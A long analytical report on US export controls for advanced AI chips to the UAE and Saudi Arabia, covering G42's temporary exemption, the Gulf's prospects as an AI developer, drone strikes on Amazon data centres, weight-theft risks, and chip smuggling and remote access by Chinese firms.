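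Moving the UAE out of group D:4 did not end the licence requirement for advanced AI chips there. BIS currently enforces that requirement only on certain D groups, including D:4, and on companies with headquarters in countries such as China. The move alone would have let every buyer in the UAE except those companies import the chips without a licence, so BIS kept the requirement for the UAE by name. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, exempts a shipment only if its final recipient and all its end users are on an approved list.

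| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed |
| MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment fund | Licence needed, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
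| Other state-owned companies, and government contractors | Licence needed |
| All other companies | Licence needed |

Companies that need a licence can apply to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

G42's temporary exemption does not apply to the UAE as a whole. A private company in Dubai that is not on the list still needs a licence, and listed buyers remain subject to separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users. Some coverage made the country's access sound broader than this. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report based on one in the Wall Street Journal, described G42 as free to buy chips for at least nine months, which is a fair summary of the company's exemption.

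However, the rule does not cap the number of chips. The reported yearly quota may still apply, because BIS describes the rule as consistent with the May 2025 agreement, but the rule does not state each listed company's share.

BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers. Each application gave officials a chance to set conditions on a particular sale. With a listed company, they have to rely on what they learn after the chips arrive.

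The exemption for government agencies has no expiry date. If G42 lost its own exemption, the UAE's armed forces could still import advanced chips for their own use. The armed forces could not simply pass those chips to G42, because the agencies' exemption excludes state-owned companies and contractors.

### G42's deadline

According to BIS's explanation of the rule, G42 and Core42 can keep their exemption by becoming American companies by 6 April 2027 or by applying for renewed approval as any other company would. The regulation itself is slightly stricter. The exemption ends automatically on that date unless BIS issues a notice, so G42 might need BIS to act even if it becomes an American company.

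The rule doesn't define "American company". Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition and did not know how G42 could meet it. Registering in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. It might instead put the most sensitive parts of its business under a separate board controlled by Americans.

G42 executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a September 2026 Bloomberg report summarised by The Next Web. They were also considering a new company based in the United States. They had made no final decision, and the report did not name a buyer. G42 declined to comment.

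A majority sale would go well beyond G42's earlier concessions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress that G42 had also agreed to build a monitoring system that American officials would use to check that nobody was breaking export rules in using G42's clusters in the UAE.

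Even American companies operating in the UAE have to be on the approved list before they can import chips without a licence. Apple and Meta are exempt because BIS named them, and BIS could amend the list. The Next Web's argument that American ownership would free G42 from having to renew its access, by turning a licence into a property right, therefore seems too strong.

Becoming American would also damage part of G42's business. G42 offers governments "sovereign AI", computing that stays under their own legal and political control. American investigators with a warrant can demand data from an American company, wherever the data is stored. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that this would "fatally compromise" the offer.

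June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring G42. That looks more likely than a sale, since an application takes little effort and the rule expressly allows one. The deadline still lets Washington ask for something in return for renewal. An obvious request would be the UAE's promised investment in American data centres, which BIS noted in July that the UAE had reaffirmed.

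### Saudi Arabia's narrower licence

In November 2025 Saudi Arabia's Humain and the UAE's G42 had equal approvals, each for the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. The July rule then gave G42 a temporary exemption but left Humain dependent on its licence. Park pointed out that Washington can revoke such a licence for a particular product or user, and called it potentially "ephemeral".

She suggested that defence ties and enforcement explain part of the difference. The UAE has been a US Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it shares only with India. BIS also keeps an export-control officer there who works with local authorities to catch smuggling. Park did not know whether Humain had a comparable arrangement. She thought links to China did not clearly distinguish the two countries, because both have them.

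The gap between the two companies may be temporary, since G42's exemption has an end date. But Humain plans to build more than 6 GW of data centers and insists it is on schedule, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, 6 GW would power 3 million chips, about 86 times as many as the United States is known to have approved for it in November 2025. Nearly all of the project therefore depends on decisions Washington has yet to make, unless other companies bring in chips under their own approvals.

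### How leverage could shift

The US government has the most leverage before it approves an export, when it can refuse the sale or attach conditions. G42's concessions on Huawei and monitoring show that this works. Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, the UAE could apply its own pressure by cutting the power, stopping equipment from leaving the country or ordering an operator to serve a particular customer.

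The UAE would probably not need to go that far. An American company with billions of dollars of equipment in Abu Dhabi, and customers who depend on it, has good reason to lobby Washington for the UAE. EnterpriseAM noted that Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, which have both invested in G42, have influence in Washington and an interest in G42's access to chips. The UAE has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute described a "genuine lock-in effect" between American cloud companies and the Gulf, and found it hard to imagine a complete policy reversal even under a Democratic Congress.

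The reported 80/20 split is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because American companies would hold most of the chips and so would suffer most if Washington stopped all deliveries to the UAE. Officials could instead remove only G42 from the approved list and leave Microsoft on it. That would work less well if the companies shared buildings and equipment, or if G42 took delivery of chips for an American tenant. In the second case, the tenant's own exemption would not be enough, because the recipient and the end users must all be on the list.

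The main reply to fears of lost control is that AI chips last perhaps three to five years, so the host country would soon need replacements, which also require American approval. AMD and Qualcomm chips fall under the same export rules as Nvidia's, and EnterpriseAM reported that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell for training. The licence requirement also covers some of the accompanying software and technical information.

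In January 2028, Stargate UAE is due to have a little over half as much compute as the largest site. If the United States stopped all chip deliveries then, and the largest site kept doubling its compute every seven months, Stargate UAE would have only about a sixth as much as the largest site a year later, even if all its chips still worked.

But it would still be a very large cluster. At 40% of peak speed, its 2 million H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in about four days. Withholding replacements would therefore do much more to preserve the American lead than to prevent misuse of the existing chips, which an operator could still use for cyberattacks.

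The campus's timetable favours Washington for some years. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط*, citing an industry report, gives the plan as 250 MW every quarter after the first 200 MW. At that pace, the remaining 4.8 GW would take almost five years. The earliest chips would be due for replacement by about the time the last building opened, so the UAE would need new deliveries throughout.

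When G42's exemption expires in April 2027, at least nine-tenths of the campus should still be empty, so Washington could demand a lot with little harm to American companies. The same demand would be riskier in 2031, when those companies might be running several gigawatts there. It would also be less effective if the UAE could buy competitive chips from China by then.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

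A third country caused the first large data-centre losses in the Gulf, although arguments about control over foreign data centres mostly concern what the host might do. In March 2026, drones directly struck two Amazon facilities in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes Amazon's description of structural damage, interrupted power and further damage from the water used to fight fires.

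Several large Emirati banks had problems with their apps and phone services at the same time. It was not clear at first whether the strikes had caused them, but a source later told Reuters that the Amazon failures had affected some banking operations.

Amazon estimated that it would need at least a day to restore power and connections. Six months later, it gave up on restoring access to anything held only in one of its three availability zones in the UAE. It was still trying to recover resources in the other two. Each zone consists of one or more data centres, kept separate from the other zones so that customers can keep working if one fails.

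The losses in Bahrain were worse. A second zone there failed in April, and Amazon could no longer restore access to its Bahrain region. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the loss of customer data as permanent.

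Most customers in Bahrain avoided that loss because they moved before the second zone failed, as Amazon had been advising since the first strike. The data that Amazon could not recover belonged to customers who had not copied it elsewhere. Amazon plans to replace the damaged infrastructure in the UAE but has not given a date for restoring services there, and it will not provide another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

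The services that Amazon listed as disrupted were mainly general computing, storage and databases. An AI developer would face a different problem, because it can protect a model by keeping a copy of the weights in another country, but it can't keep a spare set of 100,000 chips there. Replacing a destroyed cluster could take many months while memory for AI chips is sold out. Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would be less than 1% of the world's current stock of compute, so losing it would hardly change each country's share. But the loss could seriously disrupt the company that had planned to use it.

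Being run by American companies may also have made the sites more attractive targets. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it helped provide intelligence to the US military. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, told Khaleej Times that all its own facilities kept running throughout. Even if that is true, it does not show that Iran spares Emirati operators, since Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, which Khazna is building.

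### Building after the attacks

The war has changed the Abu Dhabi project without stopping it. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites six people familiar with the plans. The first phase would probably continue at its original site with added protection, and only the later phases would move. Officials were considering putting the most sensitive facilities, such as those with military data, inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect costs or completion dates, and G42 said work was progressing as planned.

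The original site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Moving later phases elsewhere would reduce the damage a single strike could do, but it would also give the UAE and its American partners more sites to guard and monitor.

Security consultants quoted by EnterpriseAM put the cost of advanced protection at up to 5% of a site's construction costs. Protection makes the building harder to destroy, but it is still within range of Iran. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed, according to The National.

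The evidence on investment is mixed. Humain planned in September to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres in the kingdom. In 2026 the UAE had about 476 MW of data centres of all kinds running and another 417 MW under construction, and tenants had already reserved everything Khazna was building. But OpenAI had not signed its lease, and Amazon had advised its customers to move. Money already committed is weak evidence of how companies will judge the risk when they choose their next site.

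After the attacks, Amazon could help customers move to data centres in other countries. But a Gulf government that runs its public services on its own chips may have nowhere else to run those services, and may not want another state to control its data.

One possible answer is a "digital embassy", a data centre abroad that remains under the laws of the country that owns the data. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter it without Estonian permission. The UAE has shown the most interest in the idea, according to Marks, but no Gulf state has a digital embassy yet. He thinks the hardest part is persuading a host country to accept computers on its territory that it can neither inspect nor control.

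## Does hosting compute make a country an AI developer?

Hosting compute does not by itself make a country an AI developer. About 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, but developers in those countries account for almost none of the compute used to train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The UAE is the best test of whether exports could change that. It has trained its own language models since 2023, and in three weeks the 35,000 chips approved for G42 could do as many operations as it took to train some leading American models. The harder problem for the UAE is finding the researchers and methods to use those chips as well as American developers do.

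### From chips to a working model

A country that hosts thousands of chips can still fail at any of these steps:

- **Access.** A local developer has to be able to use the chips. If Microsoft or OpenAI has reserved them, the developer is no better off than if they were in Virginia.
- **Researchers.** Few people have trained a very large model, and the leading companies compete to hire them.
- **Data.** Developers need text and code, and increasingly sets of tasks on which a model can practise. American companies now spend more than half their compute on methods based on such practice, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.
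- **Algorithms.** Better methods get more capability out of the same chips. Companies keep their best ones secret for as long as they can.
- **A trained model.** A run can go wrong, or it can produce a model worse than one that anyone can download for free.
- **Use.** The model needs customers, whose payments help fund the next one. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

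Even American companies with plenty of chips have had trouble with the later steps of AI development. At the end of 2025, Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute, more than OpenAI rented, but it was still trying to catch up in frontier AI. xAI built the Colossus data centres to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, Epoch AI reports. Similarly, a country could pay for a huge data centre and find that a foreign developer had the best use for it.

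### Who trains the frontier models

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg groups the models in Epoch's database of notable AI models by their developers' countries and adds up the models' estimated training compute for each country. If a model's developers come from several countries, Poleg splits its compute equally among those countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

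Poleg's chart measures something different from the 18% because it counts models by their developer's country, so a model that OpenAI trained in Abu Dhabi would count as American. The chart also leaves out models whose training compute nobody has estimated, and the compute that developers use for experiments and for serving customers. Even so, it is unlikely to be missing a third country with a large share, because developers of frontier models usually want people to know about them.

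Epoch estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% to 15% of the total. Anthropic probably had more than a million and xAI between 600,000 and 700,000. The rest of the world's chips do other work, such as ranking posts and advertisements, generating images and running freely available models. A country could therefore host a lot of compute without any of it being used for a frontier model, local or foreign.

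That may change, because OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and kept to those rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration and notes that such growth would soon require enormous spending. If the two companies approach those shares, they will use more of the chips in host countries, and local developers will find it harder to rent any.

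### The UAE's own models

Two Emirati institutions have built most of the country's well-known models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon series. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 series, partly with G42. (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is unrelated.)

By a standard rule of thumb, the compute needed to train a language model is six operations per weight for each token of training data. A token is a word or part of a word. Falcon 180B has 180 billion weights and its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁴, operations. The table applies the same rule to the other Emirati models.

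| Model | Released | Base model | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | its own | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | its own | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B | 3.5 × 10²⁴, nearly all of it Alibaba's |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | its own | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | its own | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 2026 | their own | under 10²⁶ |

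The UAE did not need a giant cluster of its own to become an AI developer. Its Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. The model was strong for its time, and Hugging Face, which hosts most freely available models, placed it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The UAE has since fallen behind. Falcon 180B used about a fifth of the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. K2-V2 used a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. In the two years between Falcon 180B and K2-V2, Emirati training runs hardly grew, while the largest American ones grew more than twentyfold.

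K2 Think also depended on China, because MBZUAI and G42 built it by further training a freely available Alibaba model to reason through problems. They reported mathematics scores close to those of much larger models, though researchers at ETH Zurich objected that some of the test problems had been in its training data. Less than a year earlier, Emirati officials had said they were "decoupling" from China in AI, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. Downloading a free model creates a much weaker tie than buying Huawei's equipment, but the UAE's best-known reasoning model was still built on foreign work. In January 2026, MBZUAI released a second version of K2 Think based instead on K2-V2, which it had trained from scratch.

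Current frontier models are far ahead of where Falcon and GPT-4 were. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Artificial Analysis recently changed how it calculates the index, so Emirati models' older scores can't be compared with these.

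A shortage of chips is probably part of why the UAE fell behind, since the United States began restricting chip sales to the country in 2023. But the shortage is easing. At 40% of peak speed, Core42's 72,000 H100-equivalents in New York State could repeat K2-V2's training in about a day, and the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could do it in seven hours.

The UAE may not need a training run as large as Grok 4's, either. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier, according to Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. G42's 35,000 approved GB300s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, or in roughly five weeks with 16-bit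 numbers.

So G42 will soon have enough chips for a training run of that size, if it keeps them for itself. It would not have enough to run experiments and serve customers on OpenAI's scale, since OpenAI had 19 times as much compute at the end of 2025. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to production lines. A company with only a few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many products or sell them as widely.

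### Could the Gulf become the third AI power?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in May 2025 that the Gulf chip deals could make the region "the third-biggest power in the AI competition" (quoted in Gunia, *Will 'massive' Gulf deals cement the US lead in the race*). If the Gulf states used the chips to train their own frontier models, they could move closer to competing with the United States. But he added that a shortage of talent might hold them back.

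The UAE and Saudi Arabia lack the skilled workforces of Silicon Valley or Shanghai, and they publish less research than other countries with similar ambitions, according to LCRS Politica's *Can the Gulf really become an AI superpower?* More than half the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, and more of them are now staying in China. The Gulf states have no comparable supply at home and have to recruit abroad. MBZUAI is opening a centre in Silicon Valley, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his American citizenship to become an Emirati. The Gulf states can pay to bring in a few hundred good researchers, which may be enough for one strong team, but it is harder to get researchers to leave the companies that have the most compute and the newest methods.

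AI itself could make a shortage of researchers less of a problem. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. A country such as the UAE, if it had many chips and access to a strong model, could then run thousands of AI systems as researchers without recruiting people from abroad. It would still need people who could choose the right problems and recognise a good result, and American companies would run the same systems on many more chips.

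It is also unclear how much the UAE wants to compete. i24NEWS reported that the UAE was not trying to rival the United States in the most advanced models and wanted to supply computing power to the region from North Africa to Central Asia. But a foreign official told CSIS that several Emirati leaders, including G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, were "true believers" in AI that could match people at nearly everything. A government whose leaders believe this has a strong reason to want its own models, whatever it says now.

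The United States and China are so far ahead in AI that a country could rank third with a small share of the world total. The UAE could plausibly be third among individual countries in hosting compute by the early 2030s, although Europe as a whole would have much more. The Middle East Institute also expects the Gulf to become a third centre of compute, but one tied to American firms and adding to American capacity. In developing models, the UAE would be competing with France, South Korea, Canada and others for a distant third place. Winter-Levy's forecast therefore seems reasonable for hosting but much less certain for model development.

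### What a compute advantage buys in time

More compute helps a developer reach a given level of capability sooner. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead (ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

The calculation is logarithmic, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Sixteen is four doublings (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), so 13 months works out to 3.25 months per doubling:

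lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A developer with twice its competitor's compute would be about three months ahead, and one with four times as much would be six and a half months ahead. Going from 16 times to 32 times would add only another three months.

The observed American lead over China is about half the predicted one. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months, and 80,000 Hours gives 6.5 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the shortfall from the prediction to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. It estimates that distillation saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months, the same as having four times as many chips.

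The evidence for these numbers is thin, although they are consistent with one another. The institute based its figure for distillation on a few experiments, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Other estimates are lower. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk, however, suspects that Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months from following the Americans, because they can also buy older training data cheaply and read about methods that others have already shown to work. It also adds about two months to the observed gap because American companies delay releasing their best models.

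All these gaps measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which depends on how fast the follower improves.

### What faster algorithms do to the estimate

The 3.25 months per doubling depends on how fast the whole field is moving. Researchers often combine chips and algorithms into "effective compute", so that an algorithm that halves the operations needed for a result counts the same as doubling the chips. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year, the lead is:

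lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(g)

A 16-fold compute advantage translates into a 13-month lead if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so algorithmic improvements would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.6.

Kaplan's post suggests that algorithms have contributed more than this. He compares models' scores on a capability index with their "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it on tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives the figures. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also had nearly identical losses, and scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss than all three but scored only 137. Developers were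 making large gains in the later stage of training, without a better base model.

This could make the American lead either shorter or longer than 13 months:

| Growth in effective compute per year | Example | Lead from 16 times the compute | Lead from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | training compute flat, algorithms 6-fold | 19 months | 4.6 months |
| 13-fold | training compute 5-fold, algorithms 2.6-fold | 13 months | 3.2 months |
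| 30-fold | training compute 5-fold, algorithms 6-fold | 10 months | 2.4 months |

If faster algorithms add to growth in training runs, everyone progresses faster and a fixed advantage in chips gives a shorter lead. If faster algorithms have mostly replaced that growth, as the small Claude runs might suggest, the same advantage could give a longer lead. Kaplan's figures cover one company, so they aren't enough to tell which row is closest.

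The formula also assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms. A company that keeps a better method secret is further ahead than its chips alone would suggest, and its competitors catch up when the method leaks. But researchers also need compute to test new methods. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to find better methods faster than developers with many. Other Epoch AI research suggests that some improvements depend on large training runs, so rapid progress in software may also require more compute. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research. Kaplan's account therefore gives reason to doubt how closely a model's quality depends on the size of one training run, but much less reason to doubt the value of having a lot of compute overall.

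As estimated earlier, a year of exports at the full UAE quota could leave the United States with 4% less new compute. Under the formula, American developers would lose about six days if they had 4% less compute to work with.

The formula gives a misleading answer for G42. It implies that a 19-fold disadvantage in chips would put G42 only 14 months behind OpenAI. That might be right for a company with OpenAI's researchers, data and methods but a nineteenth of its chips. Chinese developers are close enough to that description to make the estimate useful, but G42 so far is not.

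### What a host gets from inference

A country that never trains a frontier model can still gain a lot from running models trained elsewhere. Its government and companies can use AI on local chips and keep sensitive data in the country. Core42 has deployed OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS models for customers who want that kind of control, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development*.

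Hosting also brings in money. At the rates in the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE might earn nearly $5 billion a year. In its national strategy, the UAE expects AI to contribute $91 billion to its economy by 2031. A few gigawatts of computing capacity could produce revenue on that scale at today's prices, but much of it would go to the chips' American owners and to replacing hardware every few years.

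Bargaining power may matter more to Gulf governments than the revenue from hosting compute. The Middle East Institute argues that a country offering both cheap oil and large amounts of compute would matter more to its partners. Winter-Levy warned that if much of America's computing power ended up in the Gulf, governments there could gain "some significant degree of leverage" over American technology companies and foreign policy. The UAE could have that leverage even if it had no good models of its own.

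### The risk to model weights

A country that stole a model's weights could skip most of the steps between having chips and having advanced AI. The weights contain the result of all the research, data and computation that went into the model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. OpenAI has to put a working copy of its weights in Abu Dhabi to serve users from there. CSIS warned that keeping weights abroad raises the risk of theft if a data centre's security is inadequate. The thief could be the host government, an employee or a third country such as China.

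CSIS's researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and they found no evidence against this. They were less sure that commercial standards would protect a data centre in either the UAE or the United States from government spies. Anthropic has since begun training its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make their weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A company worried about theft could also keep its newest models at home and run only older ones in the Gulf, although its customers there might object.

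Stealing the weights of a released American frontier model would save a thief roughly seven months, because good Chinese models are free to download and trail the American frontier by about that long. Stealing an unreleased model could save a couple of months more. The advantage would shrink as free models improved, and the thief would not learn from the weights how to train the next model, though a strong enough model might help with the research.

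Competitors can learn from a model's answers without stealing its weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that this method, called distillation, gets around the defences companies have built against theft. A developer in Beijing can collect answers as easily from a model running in Texas as from one in Abu Dhabi. Keeping chips at home reduces the risk of stolen weights but does little about distillation, which the Institute for Progress estimates is already worth half of the American lead.

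## What do exports to allies do to China's position?

Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia, and smugglers had probably brought another 660,000 into China by the end of 2025. Together these make up at least a third of Chinese companies' compute. Little of this compute is known to have come through the Gulf. Refusing to export could instead lead buyers to turn to Huawei, though Huawei's entire 2026 output would not fill the UAE's quota for one year.

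### Smuggled chips

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number in two ways. One estimate covers chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other covers chips on sale inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. They describe about 157,000 missing or diverted chips, with as much compute as 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that compute. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted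 only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations.

Epoch then lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it because investigators miss a lot of smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. For example, if half of the 282,000 reached China and that half made up a quarter of all smuggling, the true total would be about 560,000.

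Epoch calculates the resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so journalists have been able to find and interview the sellers. Epoch assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that most sold 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds about a fifth for chips that buyers import without using these sellers.

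| Estimate, through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median was about 3% of the world's compute at the time, or roughly what xAI had. Other estimates are close to this, but they are not independent. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and Epoch based much of its resale model on that work. ChinaTalk's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also starts from the CNAS figure. A single case can also change the estimates. News of the Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

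Trade records offer a separate check. Epoch AI found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. But some of those servers may not have contained AI chips, and customs records also differ for innocent reasons.

A newer figure from SemiAnalysis is higher than Epoch's estimate. SemiAnalysis found that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 2 kilowatts each, that would be 750,000 chips, and many of them are probably Blackwells, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s. The figure may include chips smuggled in 2026, which Epoch's estimate does not cover.

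For comparison, the United States has approved direct shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, although approval did not guarantee delivery.

### Would counting server racks be enough?

David Sacks argued in May 2025 that it would be easy to keep the Gulf's chips out of China. AI servers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, he said, so an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks". Patel and colleagues, who supported the deals, also thought physical inspections were essential.

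Zvi Mowshowitz replied in a ChinaTalk article that racks are large but the chips inside them are small and very valuable, so counting racks does not verify what they contain. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, doubted that BIS had enough staff to inspect data centres seriously. A former head of the bureau had told him in 2022 that it had only two people in China for site visits. Mowshowitz worried more about remote access, because a Chinese company could use the chips over a network while every rack stayed in place.

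The Megaspeed case gives both sides some support. Comparing import records with a count of hardware at the company's sites suggested that 50,000 chips were missing, so Sacks is right that inspectors can detect very large losses. But the count came too late to prevent the loss, and it could not recover the chips.

OpenAI's o3 model, prompted by Mowshowitz, guessed that between 5% and 50% of G42's chips would be diverted if rack counts were the main safeguard. G42 is due to receive a fifth of the UAE's quota, so that would be 12,500 to 125,000 H100-equivalents a year. A chatbot's guess is poor evidence, and G42 has since accepted American monitoring of its clusters. But even the upper figure is only about a quarter of what Epoch estimates was smuggled into China in 2025. The documented cases also involve Southeast Asia much more often than the Gulf.

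### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The developer rents the chips from a data-centre company, sends its data and instructions over a network, and downloads the finished model. US export rules generally allowed this until November 2026.

The Institute for Progress forecast that Chinese companies would have remote access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, up from about 1 million in 2026, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. China's total, which also includes legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production, would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The institute made this forecast before the new US rule and used it to argue for tighter limits.

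ChinaTalk has published two estimates of its own. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up every known source in April 2026, and *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* followed in November.

| Estimate | Remote access (H100-equivalents) | China's total | Remote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
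| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 1.2 million | about 6 million, implied by the share | about 20% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

The estimates of remote access in 2026 agree better than the totals do. But ChinaTalk's range for April was 600,000 to 1.8 million, and its analyst called remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He or she asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would answer. To check the total, another ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts compared results only after both had finished, but methods this rough could agree by luck.

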